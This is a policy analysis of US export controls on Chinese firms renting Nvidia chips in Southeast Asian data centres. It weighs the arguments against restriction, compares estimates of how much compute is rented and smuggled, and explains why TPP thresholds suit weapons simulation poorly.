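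The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, was more pessimistic, telling BIS that a provider "does not have visibility into the activities of its customers" (SIIA, 2024). This conflicts with Heim and Egan less than it seems to, because their scheme needs only the customer's identity, the amount of computing, and some signs of whether the customer is training a model.

For a very large training run, that may be enough. But an engineering firm simulating an airliner's wing and a front company simulating a missile could each rent 80 chips for two weeks, and the provider could tell them apart only by finding out who was behind each company.

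## The case against restricting cloud access

Supporters of banning Chinese customers and supporters of supervising them agree that the United States benefits from limiting what those customers can rent. Opponents think the limits do more harm than good. Some of their arguments apply to any restriction: Chinese customers will switch to Chinese chips, Beijing will retaliate, and threatening to cut off access is more useful than actually doing so. Host governments and several analysts object more narrowly that Washington is acting alone, covering too many buyers, and giving BIS more work than it can do.

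Tan sets out most of these arguments but does not oppose restriction as such. He expects the United States to restrict cloud access eventually if it keeps trying to hold back Chinese AI, but worries about it acting too early or too broadly.

### Switching to Chinese chips

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, argued before the rule that China already had enough computing power. In a podcast interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he called AI "a parallel computing problem" and asked why China, with its cheap energy, could not just use four or ten times as many chips. If he is right, refusing to rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company gives up the business but barely delays the company.

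Nvidia also argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Customers that cannot rent Nvidia chips would pay Huawei instead, and Huawei could use the money and experience to improve its chips until other countries wanted them too.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, disputes Huang's starting point. It estimates that Huawei will make 300,000 to 600,000 of its best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, this year. For training, it rates the chip slightly below the H20, a weakened model that Nvidia designed for China. Much of Huawei's production also depends on parts it stockpiled from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before controls tightened.

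Adding more chips only partly makes up for weaker ones. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its stored data, often limits how fast the chip can run a finished model. The 910C reads 3.2 terabytes per second and a Blackwell chip reads 8, so a data centre needs two and a half 910Cs to match one Blackwell chip's bandwidth. Spreading the work over more chips also sends more data through the links between them, which are slower than memory even in the best machines. Eight Blackwell B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4 with one another. This slows the training of large models most, because the chips must repeatedly stop to combine their results.

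This reply applies to the most advanced AI models. Huang's point is stronger for small models, and stronger still for physics simulation, because China already runs the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer on its own processors.

Data centres outside China might also switch to Chinese chips. Tan warns that customer checks raise costs, so foreign-owned operators may prefer Chinese chips that don't require them. But he also says Chinese providers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. The November rule may make that shortage worse, because Chinese companies that lose their rented Nvidia chips will compete for Huawei's at home.

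Malaysia's experience also counts against the argument. The country signed several cooperation agreements with China in April 2025. A month later, after BIS issued new guidance, its government distanced itself from a plan to use Ascend chips in a national AI project, according to Seer and Tseng's *Courting the “compute neutrals”*. American pressure moved this government away from Huawei, although a private operator might have chosen differently.

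Supporters of restriction can add that Beijing already requires Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips, so some of the switching will happen whatever Washington does. Since 19 November, the visible effect in Southeast Asia has been disrupted deliveries of Nvidia servers, which Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026) describes. There is little sign yet of a move to Huawei, but a few weeks is too short for operators to change suppliers. The risk that they switch to Huawei will grow if its output does, especially as analysts expect Southeast Asia's market for leased data centre space to grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

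### Retaliation by China

Tan expects restrictions on cloud access to invite the kind of response China made to American export controls in 2025. That year the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries in which restricted Chinese companies held a majority. Partly because of this and partly because of high American tariffs, China's commerce ministry imposed sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, and American arms makers need the magnets. Both governments then suspended their measures under a one-year truce.

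The day after BIS announced the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to control business in other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

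Two days later, as the rule took effect, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where they held hands and briefly hugged, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They agreed to maintain the trade truce, which was due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The dispute over chips remained unresolved, and China does not seem to have carried out its threat yet.

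China's behaviour earlier in 2026 suggests that the threat is real but that the response might be mild. In June the commerce ministry protested against an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in chip controls, probably the BIS guidance of 31 May, but Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) mentions no countermeasures. In August, after measures by two other American agencies, China tightened controls on exports of drone parts and technology to the United States, opened a national security investigation into imported office equipment and put six American organisations on a countermeasure list. The ministry described these countermeasures as restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

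The lack of reaction from China since 19 November is weak evidence that it will let the rule stand. Data centres can keep serving existing Chinese customers until 17 February, so many of those customers have not lost anything yet.

Supporters of restriction reply that export controls give the United States something to trade. Tan notes that Washington secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending its new controls. In that deal, however, the United States gave up a restriction to keep buying minerals it was already buying. If the November rule ends the same way, it will have achieved little beyond a delay.

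### Keeping the cut-off as a threat

Suppose a Chinese developer signs a six-year contract for 10,000 Nvidia chips in Thailand and writes all its software for them. If the United States cut it off in the fourth year, during a military crisis, the developer would immediately lose computing power that it could not quickly replace. If the United States had banned the rental at the start, the developer would have spent those years learning to use Huawei's chips, and a later threat would have little effect. Tan's warning that Washington can use the cut-off only once rests on this reasoning. He writes that contracts of five to seven years are common among the region's Chinese customers, so this kind of dependence was already growing.

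The argument works only if Chinese companies stay dependent. Tan himself thinks American leverage over physical chips is waning as Beijing promotes domestic ones, and the same could happen with rentals. A developer cut off after three years would also keep the models it had already trained. The threat of a cut-off could therefore lose much of its value before the United States uses it.

Tan also reports a good reply from supporters of the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would give BIS the power to cut off access, which BIS could threaten to do without doing it. Someone who wants to keep the cut-off in reserve therefore has a reason to support the bill, if they trust BIS to wait.

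The November rule has already used up some of the leverage the United States has from Chinese customers' dependence on rented computing. Case-by-case licensing could preserve the rest, since BIS can approve a rental with conditions and tighten them in a later licence. But if suppliers and lenders drop Chinese customers before BIS decides anything, the dependence will end and the United States will have gained no concession in return.

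### Lost business in host countries

Restricting cloud access could cost Malaysia a lot of investment. Data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, as Mustaffa reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Operators need funding before they can build, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply with US rules, "could face trouble securing funding".

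Investors reacted quickly, and MN Holdings, a Malaysian data centre stock, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected American restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across the region.

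Estimates of the total loss are rough. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that operators in Southeast Asia have signed for "may not happen". He added that operators may reserve far more electricity than they currently need, to lock in the price, so some of that capacity was speculative anyway. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of the region's capacity at 32 to 63 per cent, but the link could be a Chinese owner or lender rather than a Chinese tenant. Data centres that mainly serve social media and online shopping may lose much less.

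Thai institutions disagree about how the rule would affect Thailand. Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports that the Board of Investment expects no effect because the country's main digital investors are American. Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป ...* (2026) reports that TDRI, a Thai think tank, sees a risk to 750 billion baht of data centre projects. According to TDRI, the risk to each project depends on how much it relies on the technology and how close it is to Chinese companies. Both could be right, since a country with mostly American data centres can still have some very exposed local ones.

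Opponents also expect host countries to resist American authority over data centres on their soil. So far these governments have mostly complied and bargained. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to follow the US rule and said it would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he also said the United States had yet to provide evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips illegally.

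The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a firmer position in parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He agreed that American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but rejected any limit on Chinese companies investing there and making chips for their own markets. He was speaking about chip manufacturing and did not say whether Malaysian operators should be free to rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Five days later he called the American restrictions quite worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

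Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and discussing "trusted access for Singapore companies" with Washington. Indonesia and Brazil seem to have reacted less publicly.

The governments' caution makes sense because so much American investment is at stake. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China. Resistance may grow if BIS refuses many licences, but the first weeks offer little support for the prediction that host countries would defy the rule.

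### More rules than BIS can enforce

BIS now has to process licence applications for chip sales to five more countries, decide which rentals to Chinese customers may continue, and find the operators that don't apply. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects. According to Tan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS was already stretched by its work on hardware. If BIS cannot check what operators tell it, the rules will burden honest operators with legal fees and lost customers without stopping dishonest ones.

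Cloud companies will have to do most of the checking, which is one reason the industry objects. A trade group told BIS in 2024 that providers cannot see what their customers do, and it would presumably say the same about many resellers' clients. American agencies may also have too little time or interest to help when foreign governments ask. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry says the Department of Justice and the FBI did little to assist its investigations into server sales despite repeated requests.

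Supporters of restriction can answer that BIS does not need to inspect every data centre, because operators fear losing their supply of chips. The Megaspeed case gives some evidence for this. Mustaffa reports that after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had data centre operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The US listing therefore led another government to do much of the enforcement, though this works only against companies that BIS can name.

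The exemption for American companies also saves BIS a lot of work, since they include the biggest cloud providers.

### A narrower or shared restriction

That exemption is also one of the main complaints about the breadth of BIS's rule. It could favour American cloud companies and raise costs for other operators, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not published evidence of diversion for each of the five countries, or shown that more licences would work better than enforcing the old rules.

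BIS also did not ask for comments before the rule took effect, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Advance notice would have let companies object to the choice of countries, but it would also have given Chinese customers and their suppliers months to fill data centres with chips. That risk is a fair reason to act quickly on rentals, but a weaker reason to keep the evidence about Thailand or Brazil private.

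Tan suggests a much narrower control. BIS would start with strict customer checks on organisations linked to the Entity List, audit customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power, and examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. The November threshold, equal to 758 H100s, is far below that size. This would give BIS fewer cases and leave most commercial customers alone, but it would miss nearly all physics simulation and many useful smaller models.

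Seer and Tseng, who work with a think tank funded by Taiwan's government, want Washington to share oversight with host countries. They argue that enforcement alone cannot close the gaps, and that treating Malaysia only as a smuggling risk could push it towards China. They propose a joint framework in which data centres using American technology would disclose their suppliers and final customers. It would also include a list of trusted sites and a system for cross-checking what customers say they are doing.

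Malaysia would still lose some Chinese tenants under a shared scheme, so the United States would have to offer something in return, such as easier access to chips. But Malaysia may be willing to do some of the oversight itself. 박 reports that on 12 November, a few days before BIS announced its rule, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips. If the law required operators to report their tenants and Malaysia shared the reports, BIS could learn who was renting without claiming authority over every data centre in Johor.

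## How much computing power restricted users rent

Nobody has published a count of the computing power that restricted users rent. BIS gave no figure when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). None of the four major American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their machines serves firms headquartered in China, according to its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The public evidence consists of some rough estimates of the total and a few deals, mostly reported by newspapers citing unnamed sources. Nearly all of it concerns Chinese AI companies.

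### Rentals that journalists have found

Tan describes the INF Tech and Tencent rentals in the table below. The information on ByteDance's arrangements comes from Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* and Tom's Hardware, both relaying the Wall Street Journal. The last row comes from TechSpot, relaying the Financial Times.

| Customer | Place | Date | Chips | Price | Status |
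|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | Reported November 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwells | No figure | In use |
| Tencent | Japan | December 2025 | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | Deal agreed |
| ByteDance, through Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | Since February 2025 | H100s, number unknown | No figure | In use |
| ByteDance, through Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | Reported early 2026 | About 36,000 B200s | Over $2.5 billion for the hardware | Planned |
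| ByteDance | Indonesia | Reported early 2026 | Over 7,000 B200s | No figure | Under consideration |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Singapore and Malaysia | Growing since April 2025 | Unknown | No figure | In use |

The 36,000 chips listed for ByteDance in the table were only planned. Aolani is a small company that investors including the Singapore firm K3 Ventures set up in late 2023, according to The Decoder. Its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that it was operating about $100 million of hardware, equivalent to roughly 4,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The planned cluster would cost 25 times as much, and Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who was paying. Reuters could not immediately verify the plan. Nvidia had no objection to it, but the cluster would be more than 100 times the threshold in the November rule, so it would now need a licence unless the work was exempt.

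Tencent's rental price comes to $80,000 per chip, compared with about $70,000 per chip to buy the hardware for the Aolani cluster. A rental price above the purchase price suggests a contract lasting several years, but it does not show how many of the 15,000 chips Tencent is using today.

The reports about Alibaba may matter most for export controls, because they concern the training of its latest large language models. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that training had shifted steadily to Southeast Asia since April 2025, when Washington tightened its chip controls. These reports are also the hardest to use in an estimate, because they don't give the number of chips.

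Even if we knew how much computing power Chinese companies rent, we might not know what they use it for. ByteDance reportedly wants the Malaysian chips for AI research outside China and to meet global customer demand. About a quarter of its revenue comes from abroad, and it has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Some of what analysts count as Chinese computing power may therefore serve users in other countries, for example by recommending videos to people in Brazil.

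### Megaspeed and suspected smuggling

Tan calls such rentals "perfectly legal" under the law as of May 2026. Smuggling means moving the chips themselves into China without the necessary licence. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, may involve both rentals and smuggling.

Bloomberg, whose reporting Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. If Chinese companies used those 86,000 remotely, the rentals were probably lawful, unless Megaspeed had a Chinese parent or knew of a weapons use. If the other 50,000 went to China, they were smuggled. But some may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

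The US government has not accused Megaspeed of a specific crime. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. No charges or court filings were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November, but a listing does not require proof of smuggling.

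Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, a year later, police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed an offence. But they concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role, so they issued a warning and barred her from returning. Megaspeed says it takes export controls "extremely seriously", has cooperated with US authorities and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

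Malaysian customs officers and the trade ministry are checking whether Megaspeed's local unit re-exported any of the chips it imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Customs officers' findings could settle the main factual question. Malaysian police have been conducting a broader investigation since April 2025, The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports.

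Trade statistics suggest that a lot of hardware has gone from Malaysia to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chips smuggled into China belong in estimates of what China owns, even if a Malaysian cloud company first bought them to rent out.

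### Adding up different chips

To compare an Ascend 910C in Shenzhen with a B200 in Osaka, analysts convert both into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk compare chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. They count a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, although Nvidia's published speeds put it closer to 2.3. They count Huawei's 910C as 0.77 of an H100 and Nvidia's H20 as 0.15.

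Counts in H100 equivalents don't reflect differences in memory or software. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models because it has more memory bandwidth, yet China's roughly 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s. The counts also don't show whether the chips are switched on.

By this measure, INF Tech's rental is about 5,800 H100-equivalents and Tencent's is 37,500. Aolani's existing machines add about 4,000, so the countable deals in the table come to about 47,000. ByteDance's two unconfirmed projects would raise that to roughly 155,000. Published estimates of the total are four to seven times higher, so they depend heavily on other arrangements.

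ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor is probably the largest of its kind. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), of SemiAnalysis, credited it with triggering Johor's rise to the world's second-largest AI hub. Satellite images show how fast the area has grown. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one campus there grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* describes a site across the strait in Indonesia where another 84,000 are running.

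Images of cooling equipment can show roughly how much computing power a building holds, but they don't show who is using it. Epoch AI lists the owner of the Johor campus's chips as unknown and names no tenant at either site. ByteDance probably rents some of the Johor campus but not all of it, and attributing the whole campus to ByteDance would nearly double some estimates of Chinese rentals.

### Between 670,000 and 9 million

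In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post for the newsletter The Substrate, King (2026) estimated the total at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents.

The upper figure comes from working out how much computing power is for rent anywhere:

1. Companies bought about 20 million H100-equivalents of American-designed AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. (The figure of 15 million quoted earlier seems to be an older count.)
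2. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services, leaving about 16 million.
3. She subtracted the computing power that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers, leaving about 11 million.
4. Some of the rest belonged to a category of other Nvidia customers. After sorting through these, she was left with about 9 million that anyone could rent.

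This figure is the most that Chinese companies could rent, and they would reach it only if every other commercial customer rented nothing. King says it is far above anything journalists have reported.

The lower figure of 670,000 is based on reports that Chinese companies are renting from particular providers. If the reports are accurate, King thinks the true total is probably close to this figure. Undiscovered rentals would make the true total higher, but announced deals may start late, shrink or be cancelled, and King's discussion of Malaysia covers computing power that China "is renting, or will be renting". A total that includes future rentals is a lower bound on today's use only if unreported rentals exceed the contracted computing power that hasn't yet been delivered.

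### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria started from many of the same reports but used a range for each one to reflect his uncertainty. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count was known. He gave wider ranges to Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and to rentals in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor was the biggest variable and got the widest range. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

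A Monte Carlo simulation picked a random value from each range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The median total was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The simulation shows how uncertainties about individual clusters combine into uncertainty about the total. Because evidence about undiscovered rentals is missing, the multiplier for them is a judgement, and a different analyst could choose a larger one and get a much higher median. A single new piece of information can also change such an estimate considerably. When prosecutors alleged that people at the server maker Supermicro had diverted billions of dollars' worth of servers, the estimate from Zakaria's similar simulation of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

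King treats the two estimates as similar, although ChinaTalk's is about 50 per cent higher. Her figure is within ChinaTalk's range, but near the bottom. Their agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both rely on news coverage of the same companies. If the reports about Johor were wrong, both estimates would probably be wrong in the same direction.

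Both figures also date from spring 2026. The Johor campus has since doubled in size, and the November rule has disrupted some rentals, so the current total could be well above or below either one.

### What China owns

ChinaTalk made similar estimates for chips inside China. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in more detail, and its comparison with other sources implies a figure for the rest.

| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk (H100-equivalents) | ChinaTalk's range | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) |
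|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | About 1.2 million, including domestic chips |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Included above |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No estimate |

The estimates of legal imports are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The estimates of domestic production are less certain, partly because nobody outside China has tested many of the chips thoroughly.

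Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, neither of which counts rented chips. It first collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and journalists, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed made up nearly nine tenths of that total. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of what is smuggled. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The median estimates were 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

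Adding the totals for rented and smuggled chips risks counting some chips twice. For example, if a Malaysian cloud company with Chinese customers buys 10,000 chips and secretly sends 4,000 of them to Shenzhen, an analyst may count all 10,000 as rented, and the 4,000 may also appear in an estimate of smuggling. Megaspeed's missing chips alone would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

### The 60 to 80 per cent increase

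King says renting could increase China's computing power by more than 60 per cent on her own estimate, and by at least 80 per cent on ChinaTalk's. The think tank IAPS also uses the 60 per cent figure. Each percentage is the rented total divided by what China owns. If 670,000 is 60 per cent of what China owns, then China owns about 1.1 million; if 1,026,000 is 80 per cent, it owns about 1.3 million.

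Those totals are close to the estimates of China's legal imports and domestic chips. They leave no room for the hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100-equivalents that both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk think China has. Including them makes the increase much smaller:

| What China owns (H100-equivalents) | Increase from renting 670,000 | Increase from renting 1,026,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, without smuggled chips: 1.2 million | 56% | 86% |
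| ChinaTalk, without smuggled chips: 1.36 million | 49% | 75% |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips: 1.86 million | 36% | 55% |
| ChinaTalk, with smuggled chips: 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |

The higher percentages are a reasonable measure of how much renting adds to the computing power that China obtained legally or made itself, but they leave out smuggled chips, which Chinese companies can also use. When those chips are included, an increase of 35 to 60 per cent from renting fits the central estimates better. The true figure could easily lie outside that range. Dividing ChinaTalk's range for rentals alone by its central estimate of what China owns gives 33 to 99 per cent.

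The estimates of smuggled chips stop at the end of 2025, but some of the rentals were due to start in 2026. China was adding chips of its own in the meantime, which would lower the percentages a little further.

### Working backwards from demand

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating how much computing power China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other AI services need, rather than by counting chips. If the country's AI companies were doing more work than the chips in China could handle, the extra computing power would have to come from abroad.

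He estimated that running finished models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working around the clock. Chips serving the public sit idle part of the time, so he divided by 55 per cent to get 431,000 installed chips. Another 128,000 for training brought the total to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which raised the total to 2.8 million. Zakaria had independently reached almost exactly the same total by adding up owned, smuggled and rented chips.

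The match depends on the 20 per cent figure, which Corvino says is contested. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent. Subtracting ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million chips in China leaves between about 100,000 and 3.8 million rented H100-equivalents.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. It divides 558,000 by 20 per cent, which is supposed to be the share of chips that are working, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. Dividing only the working chips (237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training) by 20 per cent would give about 1.4 million. That is less than ChinaTalk thinks China owns, so there would be no need to rent. Chinese companies clearly do rent, so some of the assumptions must be wrong. Estimates of demand help explain what Chinese AI is used for, but they cannot yet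 show how much of it runs abroad.

### What the totals mean for AI companies

Even the lower estimate of 670,000 H100-equivalents is large enough to matter to Chinese AI companies. OpenAI has about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI, so China's rentals may amount to 40 to 60 per cent of OpenAI's supply. But a few large companies seem to rent most of this computing power. The rented chips are newer than most of those China imported legally, many of which are A100s and H20s.

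ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this computing power for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. These delays would be a serious problem for a single training run spread over Johor, Osaka and Virginia. They matter much less when all the chips are in one building, because the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and data and collect the results. The reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in Southeast Asia are also evidence against ChinaTalk's view.

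Smaller rentals can be useful too. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. That is true of the frontier in 2026, but at the efficiency DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in 2024, the same chips could train a model like V3 in about three weeks.

### Why they say so little about weapons

A weapons laboratory could rent a useful amount of computing power without visibly changing any of these totals. The engineering firm's 80 H100s would be less than 0.01 per cent of ChinaTalk's median, and ChinaTalk's range is wide enough to fit 15,000 rentals of that size.

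H100-equivalents are also the wrong unit for most weapons simulation, which needs FP64 arithmetic. Nvidia's data sheets list a peak of 67 trillion FP64 operations per second for the H100 and little more than one trillion for the newer B300. These estimates count a B300 as more than two H100s, but its peak speed on a simulation that depends on FP64 would be about one-fiftieth of one H100's. The estimates also exclude supercomputers without AI chips, such as LineShine.

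None of the estimates measures military use. Corvino's includes 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, industrial systems and "military-adjacent" work combined, and he says he is least confident in this number because military AI "leaves essentially no public trace". Journalists tend to uncover deals big enough to need investors, server makers and a new building. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through the cloud, according to Tan, but a laboratory renting a few servers for a fortnight would use too little computing power to change the rounded estimates.

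## Whether weapons programmes would run simulations on rented machines

Whether a weapons programme would want to rent computing power depends on what its simulations need and how much it fears outsiders seeing them.

Strategic simulation means using computers to predict how weapons, vehicles and battles would behave, often because a real test would be expensive, dangerous or banned by treaty. The main kinds of simulation have quite different computing requirements.

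| Work | What the computer predicts | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear stockpile physics | Whether ageing or modified weapons would still work | FP64, memory, fast links, data from past nuclear tests |
| Hypersonic airflow | Pressure and heating on a vehicle flying at more than five times the speed of sound | FP64, memory, fast links, data from wind tunnels and flights |
| Submarine acoustics | How much noise a submarine makes and how sound travels through the sea | FP64 for design work, fast processing of sensor data at sea |
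| Code-breaking | Which key unlocks an encrypted message | Huge numbers of independent trials |
| War-gaming | How a battle might go under different plans | Many separate runs, sometimes faster than real time |

FP64 numbers have about 16 significant digits. A simulation of airflow or an explosion advances in thousands of small steps, and rounding errors carry over from each step to the next, so low-precision numbers can ruin the result. Rounding affects AI models much less.

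If an engineer halves the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation to get more detail, the machine has to store eight times as many cells. It usually has to take time steps half as long too, so it does about 16 times as much work. A simulation can therefore exceed a machine's memory before the machine becomes too slow to run it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, found that memory was often more critical than processor performance in simulating airflow.

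Slow links between processors can limit how fast a simulation runs. In one test, researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 workstations joined by an ordinary office network. Together, the workstations were faster on paper than one processor of a Cray supercomputer, but they took four times as long. The researchers predicted that even with links a hundred times faster, the workstations would reach only half the Cray's performance. Code-breaking by trying every key avoids this problem because each processor can search its own share of the keys without exchanging data with the others.

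A cloud provider can supply the processors, memory and links, but the customer has to bring the simulation program and the measurements needed to check its predictions. For nuclear weapons, these measurements are the scarcer resource. Goodman and colleagues judged that data from nuclear tests had mattered more to the American programme than fast computers, and that without them no computer then available was likely to be enough to design an advanced weapon.

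### Why TPP is a poor guide

A chip can have a high TPP and still be nearly useless for physics. The November 2026 rule counts 50 of the newer B300s as 190 H100s, but an engineer simulating airflow would do about as well with one H100 as with those 50 B300s, because the B300 is slow at FP64 arithmetic.

The same threshold of 12 million TPP therefore allows very different amounts of simulation on different chips. A customer can rent up to 757 H100s, with a combined FP64 peak of about 51 petaflops, but only 200 B300s, with a combined peak of well under one petaflop. Programmers can narrow this gap for some programs by building FP64 results out of several low-precision operations. As chip makers give up FP64 speed to improve AI performance, a TPP threshold will restrict the newest chips most and have the least effect on the older chips that suit weapons simulation.

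Ordinary processors do not count towards the threshold, and even a small cluster of them can be useful for physics. A thousand of the processors used in Fugaku would run at nearly 3 petaflops, about the speed of the slowest machine in the TOP500, and would have the fast links and FP64 arithmetic that physics codes were written for.

### The supercomputer end-use rule

One American rule does measure FP64. It is the 2022 control on supplies for supercomputers in China, which BIS extended a year later to Macau and the other D:5 countries. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s would reach the FP64 threshold.

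A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or computers will help to build, run or repair such a machine. The rule covers many ordinary components that otherwise need no licence, including processors with no special use in AI, so it is much better suited to restricting weapons simulation than a rule based on TPP.

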